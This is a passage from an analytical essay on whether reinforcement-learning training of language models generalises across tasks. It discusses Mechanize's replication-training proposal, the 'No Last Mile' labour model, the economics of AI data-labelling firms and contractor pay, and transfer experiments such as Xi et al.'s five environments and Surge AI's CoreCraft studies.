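In April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced Mechanize, the company Reed cites, which aims to automate the entire economy. That June, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they argued that RL is where language models were before GPT-3. Developers fine-tune a model on a few narrow environments, and its performance drops sharply outside them. They predict that training across thousands of varied environments will instead produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

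Mechanize sells environments, so it gains if developers believe they need thousands of them. It would also gain if the sceptics were right, because developers would then have to keep buying new environments as work changed. Dwarkesh Patel, who doubts that preparation can cover a whole job, is an investor in Mechanize.

The essay estimates how much practice the change would take, measured by the time people would need to do the same tasks. It starts from DeepSeek-R1 and scales up the computation, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), to the amount leading developers use for pre-training.

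| | DeepSeek-R1's RL stage | RL on a pre-training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Tasks, at five minutes each | 600,000 | 600 million |
| Time for a person to do them | about 6 years | about 6,000 years |

Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years, which they compare with the work that went into a product such as Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. The calculation assumes that future developers will make as many attempts at each task as DeepSeek did. If they made ten times as many, the same amount of computing would cover only a tenth as many tasks.

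The inputs are also rough. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run could have used at most about 333,000 different questions, so 600,000 may be too high for R1. On the other hand, the six years assume work around the clock, and equal about 25 ordinary working years. The first correction would lower the estimate and the second would raise it, but the estimate is intended only to give the right order of magnitude.

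A bigger problem is that the calculation doesn't show that this much practice would make a model general. The number is only the amount of practice that would use up a pre-training budget. A developer could spend the whole budget on 600 million mathematics problems and get a model that excelled only at mathematics. The expectation of general skill comes entirely from the comparison with GPT-3.

An obvious weakness of that comparison is that GPT-3's text already existed, while the environments would have to be built. The software might be affordable, since 5,000 cloned websites at $20,000 each would cost $100 million. Filling them with tasks by hand would be harder. If an expert took ten minutes to write and check each five-minute task, creating the tasks would take twice as long as doing them.

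Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, which uses software that people have already written. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to build its own version. The copy should do exactly what the original does, so the original can be used to check it. They suggest starting with small command-line tools that scramble or encrypt data, then moving on to websites, professional software and games.

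A copy of a hashing tool, for example, is easy to grade. The tool turns a file of any size into a short code, and one slip in the calculation will usually change the code completely. A grader can run the original and the copy on thousands of files and compare the results. Larger programs are harder to grade because a copy might fail only when a user does something unusual, and by the essay's own account, good tests take a lot of engineering.

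It also admits that the exercise is somewhat artificial. Programmers do sometimes reproduce old software exactly, for example to move it to a new system, but most work, such as making a consultant's slide deck, comes with neither a precise specification nor a finished original to check against. It argues that replication still trains abilities that are useful well beyond it, such as following long instructions exactly, noticing one's own earlier mistakes and maintaining quality over a project that would take a person a month.

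These abilities are useful, but the argument still has to show that they transfer, for example, that a model that learned to catch its mistakes in an encryption tool would also catch them in a client's accounts. Research on games gives some reason for caution. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues found that practice on computer-generated levels could prepare an agent for more levels of the same sort, but that success on levels designed by people depended heavily on how the generator worked.

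Barnett and colleagues think replication training could produce models that complete very complex software projects from precise designs but still aren't competent at management, or at planning outside software. They don't expect it to automate all work, and they see it as a bridge to some later method.

### Amodei's answer to Patel

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader version of the argument in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. Patel asked him why developers still pay to teach models Excel. Amodei called it a "red herring" to treat RL as different from pre-training in this respect.

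Amodei thinks RL is repeating the history of pre-training, which he saw first-hand. As he remembered it, GPT-1 learned from a small collection of mostly literary text, and getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad scrape of web pages. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. Raventós and colleagues later studied the same ability under controlled conditions. In RL, developers began with mathematics competitions, added programming and are now adding many other tasks, so Amodei expects generalisation to increase.

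Amodei said that Anthropic wants its environments to be varied enough for the model to generalise. It doesn't build them to cover every skill, just as it doesn't show a model every possible sentence in pre-training. This directly answers Patel's inference that developers wouldn't pay for so many environments unless they expected their models to generalise badly. But Amodei was speaking only for his own company, which sells the resulting models, and a developer's purpose in buying environments isn't evidence that they work.

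Amodei also said that a generally skilled model could pick up the many local details of a real job by reading about the workplace. A context of a million tokens, he said, holds what a person might need days or weeks to read, and coding agents already learn a company's software this way. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of what a newcomer needs is written down in the code. When he asks models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't coach them to improve over the months as he does his human editors. Amodei's answer therefore helps less with jobs where more of the knowledge is unwritten.

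Amodei was less certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel took this as a sign that Amodei didn't fully believe in generalisation, since people get better at things whether or not anyone can grade them. Amodei said he already saw substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, though he gave no figures. He allowed that it might stop partway, so that models would master the checkable work and only some of the rest.

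A technical difference also gives reason to doubt that RL will follow the path of text prediction. Text prediction gives the model a correct answer at every token, while RL may give it only one score for a whole slide deck. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher, discussed this difference in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021). He agrees that varied data matters more than clever design, and advises anyone who wants a model to do one task to train it on many related tasks and then ask for the one they want. But he thinks RL absorbs varied data poorly. By his "hand-wavy" estimate, the number of attempts RL needs, compared with learning from correct answers, grows with the variety of starting situations multiplied by the variety of possible actions.

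Jang was imagining a robot that learns from its own experience, with no expert to copy. A language model starts RL with a fair idea of which actions are sensible, which should greatly reduce the second factor. The first factor, the variety of situations, is what Amodei and Mechanize want to increase. So breadth may well work in RL but still require far more resources than it did in pre-training.

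### More tasks or different rules

Tasks can vary in several ways, and a developer who pays for the wrong kind of variety could spend a lot without getting general skill. In the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) separate three ways to give a model more practice. A developer can collect more attempts at the same slide decks, ask for new decks in the same software, or change the software itself, so that the model has different tools, its actions have different effects, or it sees different information and feedback. The researchers argue that only changing the software teaches a model to work out unfamiliar rules.

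They define an environment by its rules and propose a test for whether two environments differ. If agents try many kinds of actions in both, and the observations and feedback follow the same pattern, the two count as the same environment for learning, even if their code differs. By this standard, a thousand cloned shops with different logos and identical buttons are nearly one environment. If the model always worked with the same programming tools and the same kind of grader, replication training would probably count mostly as new tasks under old rules, however many programs the model copied.

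Zhang and colleagues concede part of this case. They largely agree that if a firm will use a model only in one stable system, more tasks within that system may be enough. They also accept that careful work by experts is often the quickest way to get good environments. New rules matter when the model will face rules it hasn't seen, as it would if it were moved from one firm to another.

Like Mechanize's essay, the position paper makes an argument but reports no measurements. Amodei did say that scores on mathematics contests rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic sees the same across a wide variety of RL tasks. But contests are a held-in test for a model that has practised for them. GPT-3, FLAN and T0 provide better evidence of transfer, though they did short language tasks and learned them by imitating text.

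Proponents can reply that text prediction also looked uncertain before anyone had tried it at scale. Amodei says that in 2019 he gave it even odds. Results on tasks for which nobody had fine-tuned the model changed people's minds. The equivalent evidence for RL would be a graph of scores in unfamiliar environments against the number of training environments. Researchers have begun to collect the data for such a graph.

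## The case that human work moves from doing tasks to teaching them

The sceptics and their opponents agree that developers pay many people to write examples, rubrics and practice tasks. If the sceptics are right that each lesson teaches a model little beyond the task it covers, automation may change people's jobs more than it eliminates them. For example, a consultant who used to make slide decks would instead write rubrics for them, and would write new rubrics when clients wanted a different kind of deck.

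People make this claim in three forms, and evidence for one may not support another. The strongest is that teaching models takes about as many hours of human work as it saves. A weaker form is that teaching takes far fewer hours than the work it replaces but never ends, because what models have learned goes out of date. The third is that, however many hours it takes, teaching employs different people on different terms, such as a contractor with no fixed hours in place of a salaried analyst.

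### From "Ghost Work" to "No Last Mile"

The idea predates today's chatbots. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri described the hidden workers who label pictures, review flagged posts and settle other cases that software can't. They give the example of an Uber driver whose selfie no longer matches the photo on file because he has shaved off his beard. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who decides whether they show the same man.

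Gray and Suri call the general pattern the paradox of automation's last mile. When engineers automate a task, people have to handle the cases the new system can't. Engineers then automate some of those cases and run into others. Their book draws on interviews and surveys of workers, and it doesn't estimate how much of this work there would be in the long run.

Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, do try to calculate it. They imagine an economy with two kinds of worker. Some produce ordinary goods and services. The others do what the paper calls structured human-data work, which includes writing rubrics, judging a model's answers, auditing, and dealing with exceptions. Their work adds to a stock of AI capability, k, and part of the stock wears out every year:

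$$k_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,k_t + \eta L_S$$

Here L_S is the number of people doing data work, η is how much capability each of them adds in a year, and δ is the share of the stock that wears out. Capability then makes the ordinary workers, L_U, more productive:

$$Y = \bar{A}\,k^{\gamma}K^{\alpha}L_U^{1-\alpha}$$

Y is the economy's output, Ā is a constant, K is its machinery and other capital, and α is capital's share in production. The important quantity is γ, the approximate percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%.

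Ansari and colleagues list three reasons why capability wears out, all of which could affect a model that makes slides. Technology changes, as when an update to the slide software breaks a grader. The surroundings also change. For example, customers might start asking for decks they can read on a phone. Finally, the organisation's standard for a good deck can change because of a new brand policy or law. The total rate of wear, δ, is the sum of the rates from these three causes.

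Workers in this economy can move freely between ordinary work and data work, so the two end up paying the same. From this, Ansari and colleagues derive the share of the workforce that does data work in the long run:

$$s = \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{\gamma\,\delta + (1-\alpha)(r+\delta)}$$

The discount rate, r, measures how much less people value next year's output than today's. The share is above zero whenever capability both matters and wears out, even slightly, which explains the title.

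The formula doesn't contain η, the productivity of the people who teach. If better tools let each of them add twice as much capability, the stock of capability doubles, but a further unit is then worth only half as much relative to output. The two effects cancel exactly, so the share of people who teach stays the same.

### Which assumption makes the demand permanent

The result depends on the reasonable assumption that capability wears out and the more doubtful one that only human labour can add to it. Under these assumptions, somebody always has to teach, because otherwise the stock of capability and the economy's output would both shrink towards zero.

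Changing the equations slightly, so that machines also add some capability each year, removes the result. The human share then falls as the machines' contribution rises, and it reaches zero once machines add about as much as 6% of the workforce could (using the middle of the paper's range for each quantity). So the equations don't show whether human teaching is permanent, because the paper assumes that machines can't take it over.

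Ansari and colleagues estimate the long-run share at 5–7% of all labour. They drew 200,000 random sets of values from ranges they consider cautious, and the average share was 5.85%. But they chose the ranges for γ and δ rather than measuring them. With the other quantities at their middle values, raising γ from the bottom of its range to the top increases the share from 2.5% to 9.2%. Tripling the rate of wear, the paper's main subject, increases it only from 5.0% to 6.4%. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about how much AI capability adds to output, which economists disagree about.

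Six percent of a workforce as large as America's would be nearly ten million people. That number is less surprising because the category is broad enough to include both a bank employee who audits an AI system's decisions and a contractor who writes rubrics. Ansari and colleagues refer to "our platform data" from an online labour market, so at least some of them may have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

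### Evaluation, and work that isn't teaching

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also expects plenty of human work to remain, but for different reasons. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. He applied the argument to AI researchers' jobs in a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

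Narayanan divides software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing it, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility for what goes wrong. Coding agents speed up the middle layer, which he says was only about a third of the work to begin with. If agents made that layer instantaneous and nothing else changed, an engineer could finish at most one and a half times as many projects. He says the other two layers are arguably growing.

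Narayanan also sees a general shift of effort from building systems to evaluating them. A language model can attempt work in law, journalism and many other fields, so each improvement must be evaluated in each one. He thinks evaluation is hard to automate because it takes judgement that no program can check. He leads a team that evaluates AI agents, so he knows the work well, but he may also be inclined to think it important.

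Narayanan points to translators as evidence that jobs can survive the automation of their main task. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, he says, and the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. But this doesn't show whether translators now spend their time teaching machines. Most of the work he describes as remaining for people isn't teaching. An engineer who finds out what a customer needs, or takes responsibility for a release, produces no training data unless somebody records what she does and trains a model on it.

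His account and the teaching claim overlap on evaluation, because the same rubric can test a model before a firm uses it or score the model's attempts during training. Data companies sell rubrics for both purposes.

### Who gets the money

The best-documented of these companies is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match technology firms with engineers abroad. It switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them. Its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than in the whole of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. In November 2026, its chief executive, Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He argues that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds"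 as models become more capable.

About 91% of the revenue in those six months came from companies that make AI models. That is good evidence that the leading developers currently think human expertise is worth buying, but weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, where firms would have to keep paying for upkeep if "No Last Mile" is right. Mercor has forecast to investors that model makers will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

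Other companies have grown quickly too:

- Surge AI had more than $1 billion in annual revenue by mid-2025, without ever having taken outside investment, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its revenue for the whole of 2025 at $1.4 billion.
- Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, reached nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million, according to Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.
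- Micro1 went from $100 million a year to $500 million in eight months, according to Inc. Russia, which was relaying a TechCrunch report from 2026.

The Handshake and Micro1 figures are annualised, meaning they project the current rate over a full year. Like Mercor's, they are also gross, so they include customer payments that go straight to contractors. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, which would be $370 million to $430 million for the first half of 2026. After paying contractors, Micro1 keeps only $150 million to $200 million a year of its $500 million.

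Mercor expects to spend a smaller share of its revenue on people. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports from the same documents that Mercor forecasts a margin of 56% for 2030. At that margin, contractors could receive at most 44% of what customers pay, though they might still earn more in total if sales grew fast enough.

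In May 2026, two Mercor engineers wrote in *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) that the company was paying over $2 million a day to more than 30,000 contractors active each week. By August it was paying more than $4 million a day to 30,000 people, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). That is about $930 a week each. Sacra reports average pay of more than $85 an hour, which would make the average working week about 11 hours. The 30,000 contractors would together do roughly as much work as 8,000 full-time employees.

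### From general raters to lawyers at $400 an hour

Early chatbots learned largely from ratings by general annotators. 凤凰网's Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains why developers then turned to professionals. The chatbots had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Most of that work, unlike programming, can't be checked automatically, so developers spent billions of dollars paying professionals to write rubrics for it.

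Professionals cost more, with recruiters in October 2026 offering up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by PYMNTS. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so general annotators still seem to be the majority there. Ansari and colleagues predict such differences in pay. In their model, returns diminish as more work goes into one kind of task, so teachers move to newer ones, and pay is highest where few people have the knowledge needed.

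Some people benefit from the new work. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, invents cases and writes requests for a model to handle, such as drafting a pupil's developmental history from interview notes and school records. She earns as much from 20 hours of this as from 40 hours in her main job, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. She would also still have her main job if the contract ended.

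A woman 凤凰网 calls Katya worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it, and then joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people were writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Nobody told her whose model she was training. She liked the work and began saving for a flat. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

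Victoria, a communications consultant, told bianet that her client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project tripled at about the same time. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her last two weeks she billed three hours in total and spent many more unpaid, refreshing the page for new tasks. In April 2026 Scale AI, another data company, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included not paying workers for time spent waiting and misclassifying them as independent contractors. Hourly pay can also fall. Nolan's *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People* cites a New York Magazine report in which workers described pay for the same tasks dropping from $30 an hour to $16.

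Journalists chose these people, so we can't infer from their stories how common each experience is. The stories do support the claim that teaching work is offered on different terms from the jobs it draws on. Katya moved from doing a task to teaching it, almost exactly as the argument for this shift predicts, but the teaching lasted two days. Even if the economy always needs teachers, it may not need any particular one for long, because a developer who has enough rubrics for marketing copy can move on to tax law.

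### Taught once, performed millions of times

The main argument that teaching takes fewer hours than it saves is that a developer teaches a task once and the model then performs it millions of times. A person who helps train a model adds as many workers as the developer has computers to run, rather than the one they would add by training a new colleague.

A rough comparison of hours supports this. Ansari and colleagues cite a survey from late 2024 in which about 23% of employed Americans, or around 37 million people, had used generative AI for work in the previous week. If it saved each of them only 15 minutes a week, they saved about 9 million hours in total. Mercor's contractors work something like 330,000 hours a week, for customers who sell their models all over the world. The whole industry may be several times Mercor's size, but it would have to be nearly 30 times as large to match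 that saving. The comparison leaves out the hours users spend checking and correcting model output. Those could be considerable, but they count as teaching only if developers train on the corrections.

Training material can also be reused. Once a vendor has sold an environment to one developer, selling it to another costs almost nothing, according to ChinaTalk. American laboratories may pay four or five times as much to be the only buyer. Inc. Russia reports gross margins of 80–90% on data that Micro1 sells to several customers. But ChinaTalk also notes that an environment loses value as models improve, so vendors have a reason to sell it quickly. Sometimes the value falls because a newer model can build a replacement, so the loss doesn't always create work for people.

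Because lessons can be reused, teaching is unlikely to take as many hours as it saves. Teaching may still never end, because even a task performed millions of times needs new lessons when the software or the rules change. Reuse also affects which tasks are worth teaching.

Take an illustrative case with invented figures. Teaching a model one kind of task costs $2 million, and keeping the lesson up to date costs another $0.5 million a year. Each hour of the work that the model then does saves $20, after the cost of computing and checking. If people need h hours of this work a year, the time it takes to recover the money, in years, is

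$$T = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{20h - 500{,}000}$$

as long as h is above 25,000. Below that, the savings don't even cover the upkeep.

| Hours of use per year | Saving per year | Left after upkeep | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $4,000 | −$496,000 | Never |
| 25,000 | $500,000 | $0 | Never |
| 50,000 | $1 million | $0.5 million | 4 years |
| 125,000 | $2.5 million | $2 million | 1 year |
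| 10 million | $200 million | $199.5 million | About 4 days |

So teaching pays for itself within a year only if it gets more than 125,000 hours of use, the work of about 62 full-time employees. The biologist who looks for macrophages might spend four hours a week on it, or about 200 hours a year. Even if the initial teaching were free, the upkeep would cost 125 times what the teaching saved.

### What this does to the long tail

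The imaginary job has 1,000 kinds of task, from a few very common ones to hundreds of rare ones. If 10,000 people did this job full-time, they would work 20 million hours a year, and only the 21 most common kinds of task would reach 125,000 hours each. A developer who wanted its money back within a year would teach those 21 and leave out the other 979. The model might become very reliable at the 21, which make up 49% of the hours, while people went on doing most of the rest.

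This pattern would appear even if models could learn all 1,000 kinds equally well. That weakens Tom Reed's argument that uneven skills are a sign of limited generalisation, because some of the unevenness may only reflect which tasks were worth paying to teach. The same pattern could divide work between people and models without anybody planning it, as people teach models the common tasks and do the rare ones themselves.

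The tests that researchers build show signs of such concentration. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public benchmarks with an official list of 18,797 tasks in American occupations, and finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of the tasks, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The comparison covers tests rather than training data, and Mercor makes money by filling such gaps. Healthcare is an enormous industry, so cost and demand can't be the whole explanation, and computing work is also much easier to check.

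If teaching cost less, more kinds of task would be worth teaching. If both costs fell to a tenth, a kind of task that takes 12,500 hours a year would recover them within a year. In the imaginary job, 213 kinds of task would meet that threshold, making up 79% of the hours. The macrophage task would need a much larger fall. At a thousandth of the original cost, teaching it would cost $2,000, plus $500 a year in upkeep, and the laboratory would recover its money in about seven months. That $2,000 would buy about three days of an expert's time at $85 an hour, which is closer to coaching a new colleague than to building an environment.

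The imaginary job also assumes that all 10,000 people do each task in the same way. Foody says that an agent fails in practice unless it knows how the particular company does a task. If learning this takes training and not just a page of instructions, the lesson has only one customer, like the macrophage lesson.

Transfer would have much the same effect as cheaper teaching. If a lesson on one task also worked for four related ones, the developer could add up the savings from all five, and each would need only 25,000 hours of use in the first year instead of 125,000. Rare tasks that nobody would pay to teach separately could then be worth teaching together.

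## What training on some tasks does for others

Training a model on related tasks together saves money only if training on one task improves its performance on the others. In 2026, several groups tested whether it does by training models in some environments and comparing their scores in other environments before and after. Most of these scores rose, usually by a few percentage points, while scores in the training environments rose by much more.

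### Five small worlds

In the simplest design, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, took two small Alibaba models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained a copy of each in one of five text-based environments:

- WebShop, an online shop where the model has to find the product a customer describes
- SearchQA, a set of questions to answer with a search engine
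- TextCraft, a game about making items from Minecraft
- AlfWorld, a simulated house with chores to do
- BabyAI, a grid of rooms where the model walks to objects and picks them up

They trained with GRPO, then tested every copy in all five environments on tasks it had not practised, averaging the results of eight attempts per task. The table shows how many percentage points the 7B model gained or lost, with held-in results in bold.

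| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

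Gains average 41.5 points on held-in tasks and 3.4 points on held-out tasks. Fifteen of the 20 held-out results are positive, so some transfer is normal. But much of the held-out gain comes from BabyAI, where almost any training helped. Without it, the average held-out gain falls to about 1.7 points.

Xi and colleagues think BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they require little background knowledge. AlfWorld and SearchQA are harder because they accept only exact commands or answers and give little feedback. AlfWorld, for example, answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

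The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, plausibly because practice with a search engine taught the model to write better queries. Before this training, it tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box, which brought up irrelevant products. Afterward, it picked out the important details and searched for those.

The largest loss was on WebShop, where the score of a model trained in BabyAI fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues say the model had come to rely on the list of available actions that BabyAI shows at each step. But this doesn't explain why the 3B model, which had the same training with the same list, gained 13.1 points on WebShop. Its AlfWorld score fell by 8.7 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be luck.

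### From easy tasks to hard ones

Transfer was much stronger within an environment. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them. They then trained one copy on only the easy tasks and another on only the hard ones. These are the 7B model's scores on hard test tasks:

| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks | After hard tasks |
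|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| AlfWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

In WebShop, AlfWorld and BabyAI, training on easy tasks produced more than 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. In SearchQA it produced about 64%, perhaps because harder questions require facts that easier ones don't teach.

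Even if a job contains an endless supply of tasks, a model might not need a separate lesson for each one. If it mostly learns how an environment works, the number of lessons depends more on how many different programs and sets of rules the tasks involve than on how many tasks there are. A hundred kinds of spreadsheet task might need only a few lessons. However, a real spreadsheet program may take more lessons to learn than WebShop, because it has hundreds of commands and WebShop has only search and click.

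The paper also recommends training on easy tasks before hard ones, which it says gives the best results "in most cases". By its own scores, this order did best in five of ten cases.

### Adding a second environment

A developer who adds environments one after another needs the model to keep what it has already learned. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The model forgot little, with its score in the first environment falling by an average of 2 points after training in the second.

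In five of the 20 pairs, this training produced a better result than training in the second environment alone, but in ten it fell short by more than two points, so they are too generous in saying that it "matches or exceeds" that result. In the worst case, a model trained first in AlfWorld reached only 75.6% in BabyAI, while a model trained only in BabyAI reached 88.8%.

In the same runs, adding a second training environment barely made a model more general. Each pair leaves three environments the model hasn't trained in, which gives 60 held-out results. The average gain across these results is 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment, though two environments are still very few.

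The runs also show how far training in other environments can replace training in the environment being tested. For each environment, 16 copies of the 7B model were trained only in one or two of the others. The table compares the best of those 16 with the copy trained only in that environment.

| Environment | Before training | Best of 16 trained elsewhere | Trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 53.0 | 86.5 |
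| SearchQA | 31.2 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 49.3 | 80.9 |
| AlfWorld | 26.6 | 33.4 | 92.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |

Taking the best of 16 combinations exaggerates what a developer could expect, since nobody would know in advance which one to choose. Even with this exaggeration, training on other tasks came close to replacing practice on the task itself only in BabyAI.

Training on all five environments at once produced scores similar to those from training on them in sequence. A single model can therefore learn all five, but this experiment does not measure transfer, because it held out no environment for testing.

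### A computer shop

The data company Surge AI has run two experiments that are closer to what developers pay for. The first, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), puts a model in customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. One task is to notice that a customer's computer case doesn't fit the motherboard, recommend another and calculate the new price.

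Surge trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a single pass, with 16 attempts at each task. Experts wrote the tasks and a rubric for each. A language model judged the answers, and the reward was the share of the rubric's criteria that an answer met.

It then tried 150 other tasks from the same shop. The share on which it met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Surge calls these tasks held-out because the model hadn't practised on them, but they come from the training environment, so they are a held-in test. The gains on outside tests were smaller:

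| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (calling several software functions at once) | 91.0 | 95.5 |
| BFCL Simple (calling one function) | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer-service conversations) | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon (108 long tasks across 32 applications) | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The retail test is similar to the training, since both involve serving a shop's customers. Toolathlon is less similar, since its tasks include marking students' assignments and managing servers.

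Mehta and colleagues ran each model three times on Toolathlon. After training, the number of tasks the model completed at least once rose from 32 to 38, and the number it completed all three times rose from 10 to 19. The training may have improved the model's consistency more than it added new abilities. That is useful to a firm, though 19 tasks out of 108 is still a low rate.

In the shop where it was trained, the model scored 36.8%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (36.9%). On Toolathlon, it ranked only between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that scored just 7.2% in the shop. The training therefore raised the model's rank much more in the shop than on Toolathlon.

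According to the paper, the environment's quality, diversity and realism are key factors in this transfer. That may be true, but Surge didn't train a second model in a cheaper or less realistic shop. It lists such comparisons as future work.

### From office work to software repairs

Surge's second experiment is a better test of distant transfer. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, documents, calendars, files, web browsers and command lines. None were software engineering tasks. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 turns.

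The untrained model solved so few of these tasks that RL had little to reinforce. So Surge first used SFT on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, then RL on the same 363 tasks.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge's own 40 test tasks | Office work (held-in) | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
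| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing code in real software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The SWE-Bench Pro result matters most here, because a model that had learned only how to do office tasks shouldn't have improved at changing code. The gain amounts to about 42 more successes on 731 tasks. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is

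$$\sqrt{\frac{0.205\times0.795}{731}+\frac{0.263\times0.737}{731}}\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. A gain of 5.8 points is more than twice that, so it probably isn't due to luck in the choice of test tasks. But Surge trained the model only once, and this calculation can't show how different the result would be if it trained another.

Mehta and colleagues also compared how the model worked before and after training. On the same 731 software tasks:

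- The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.
- The share of what it read that repeated something it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%.
- It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

Together, these figures suggest that the new model works more carefully, although smaller changes aren't always better. Examples from office work suggest the same. When cataloguing a library, the old model wrote a file listing only 44 books, read it back and reported that the catalogue was complete. The new model compared two versions of the catalogue and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors. In a timetabling task, the old model had the rule that it could choose only second-year courses, but it picked a first-year course while fixing a different problem.

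There are several reasons for caution about this experiment:

- Kimi K2.6 may have passed on its own habits. Surge didn't test SFT and RL separately, so some of what looks like transfer from office work could be imitation of another model's general way of working.
- The reward encouraged effort. An attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.4 for using tools and finishing normally. This may explain some of the gain in cases where the old model gave up early, though it didn't directly reward checking.
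- Surge took some of its tools from Toolathlon's own code, so the model had practised with parts of that test's interface. It had also practised on the command line, which matters for both software tests.
- Surge sells training environments and expert data, and benefits if developers believe such training carries over.

The paper reports most of these problems itself and calls its evidence descriptive. Its claims are more modest than those in the CoreCraft paper, although its evidence for distant transfer is better.

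### Copying answers and practising

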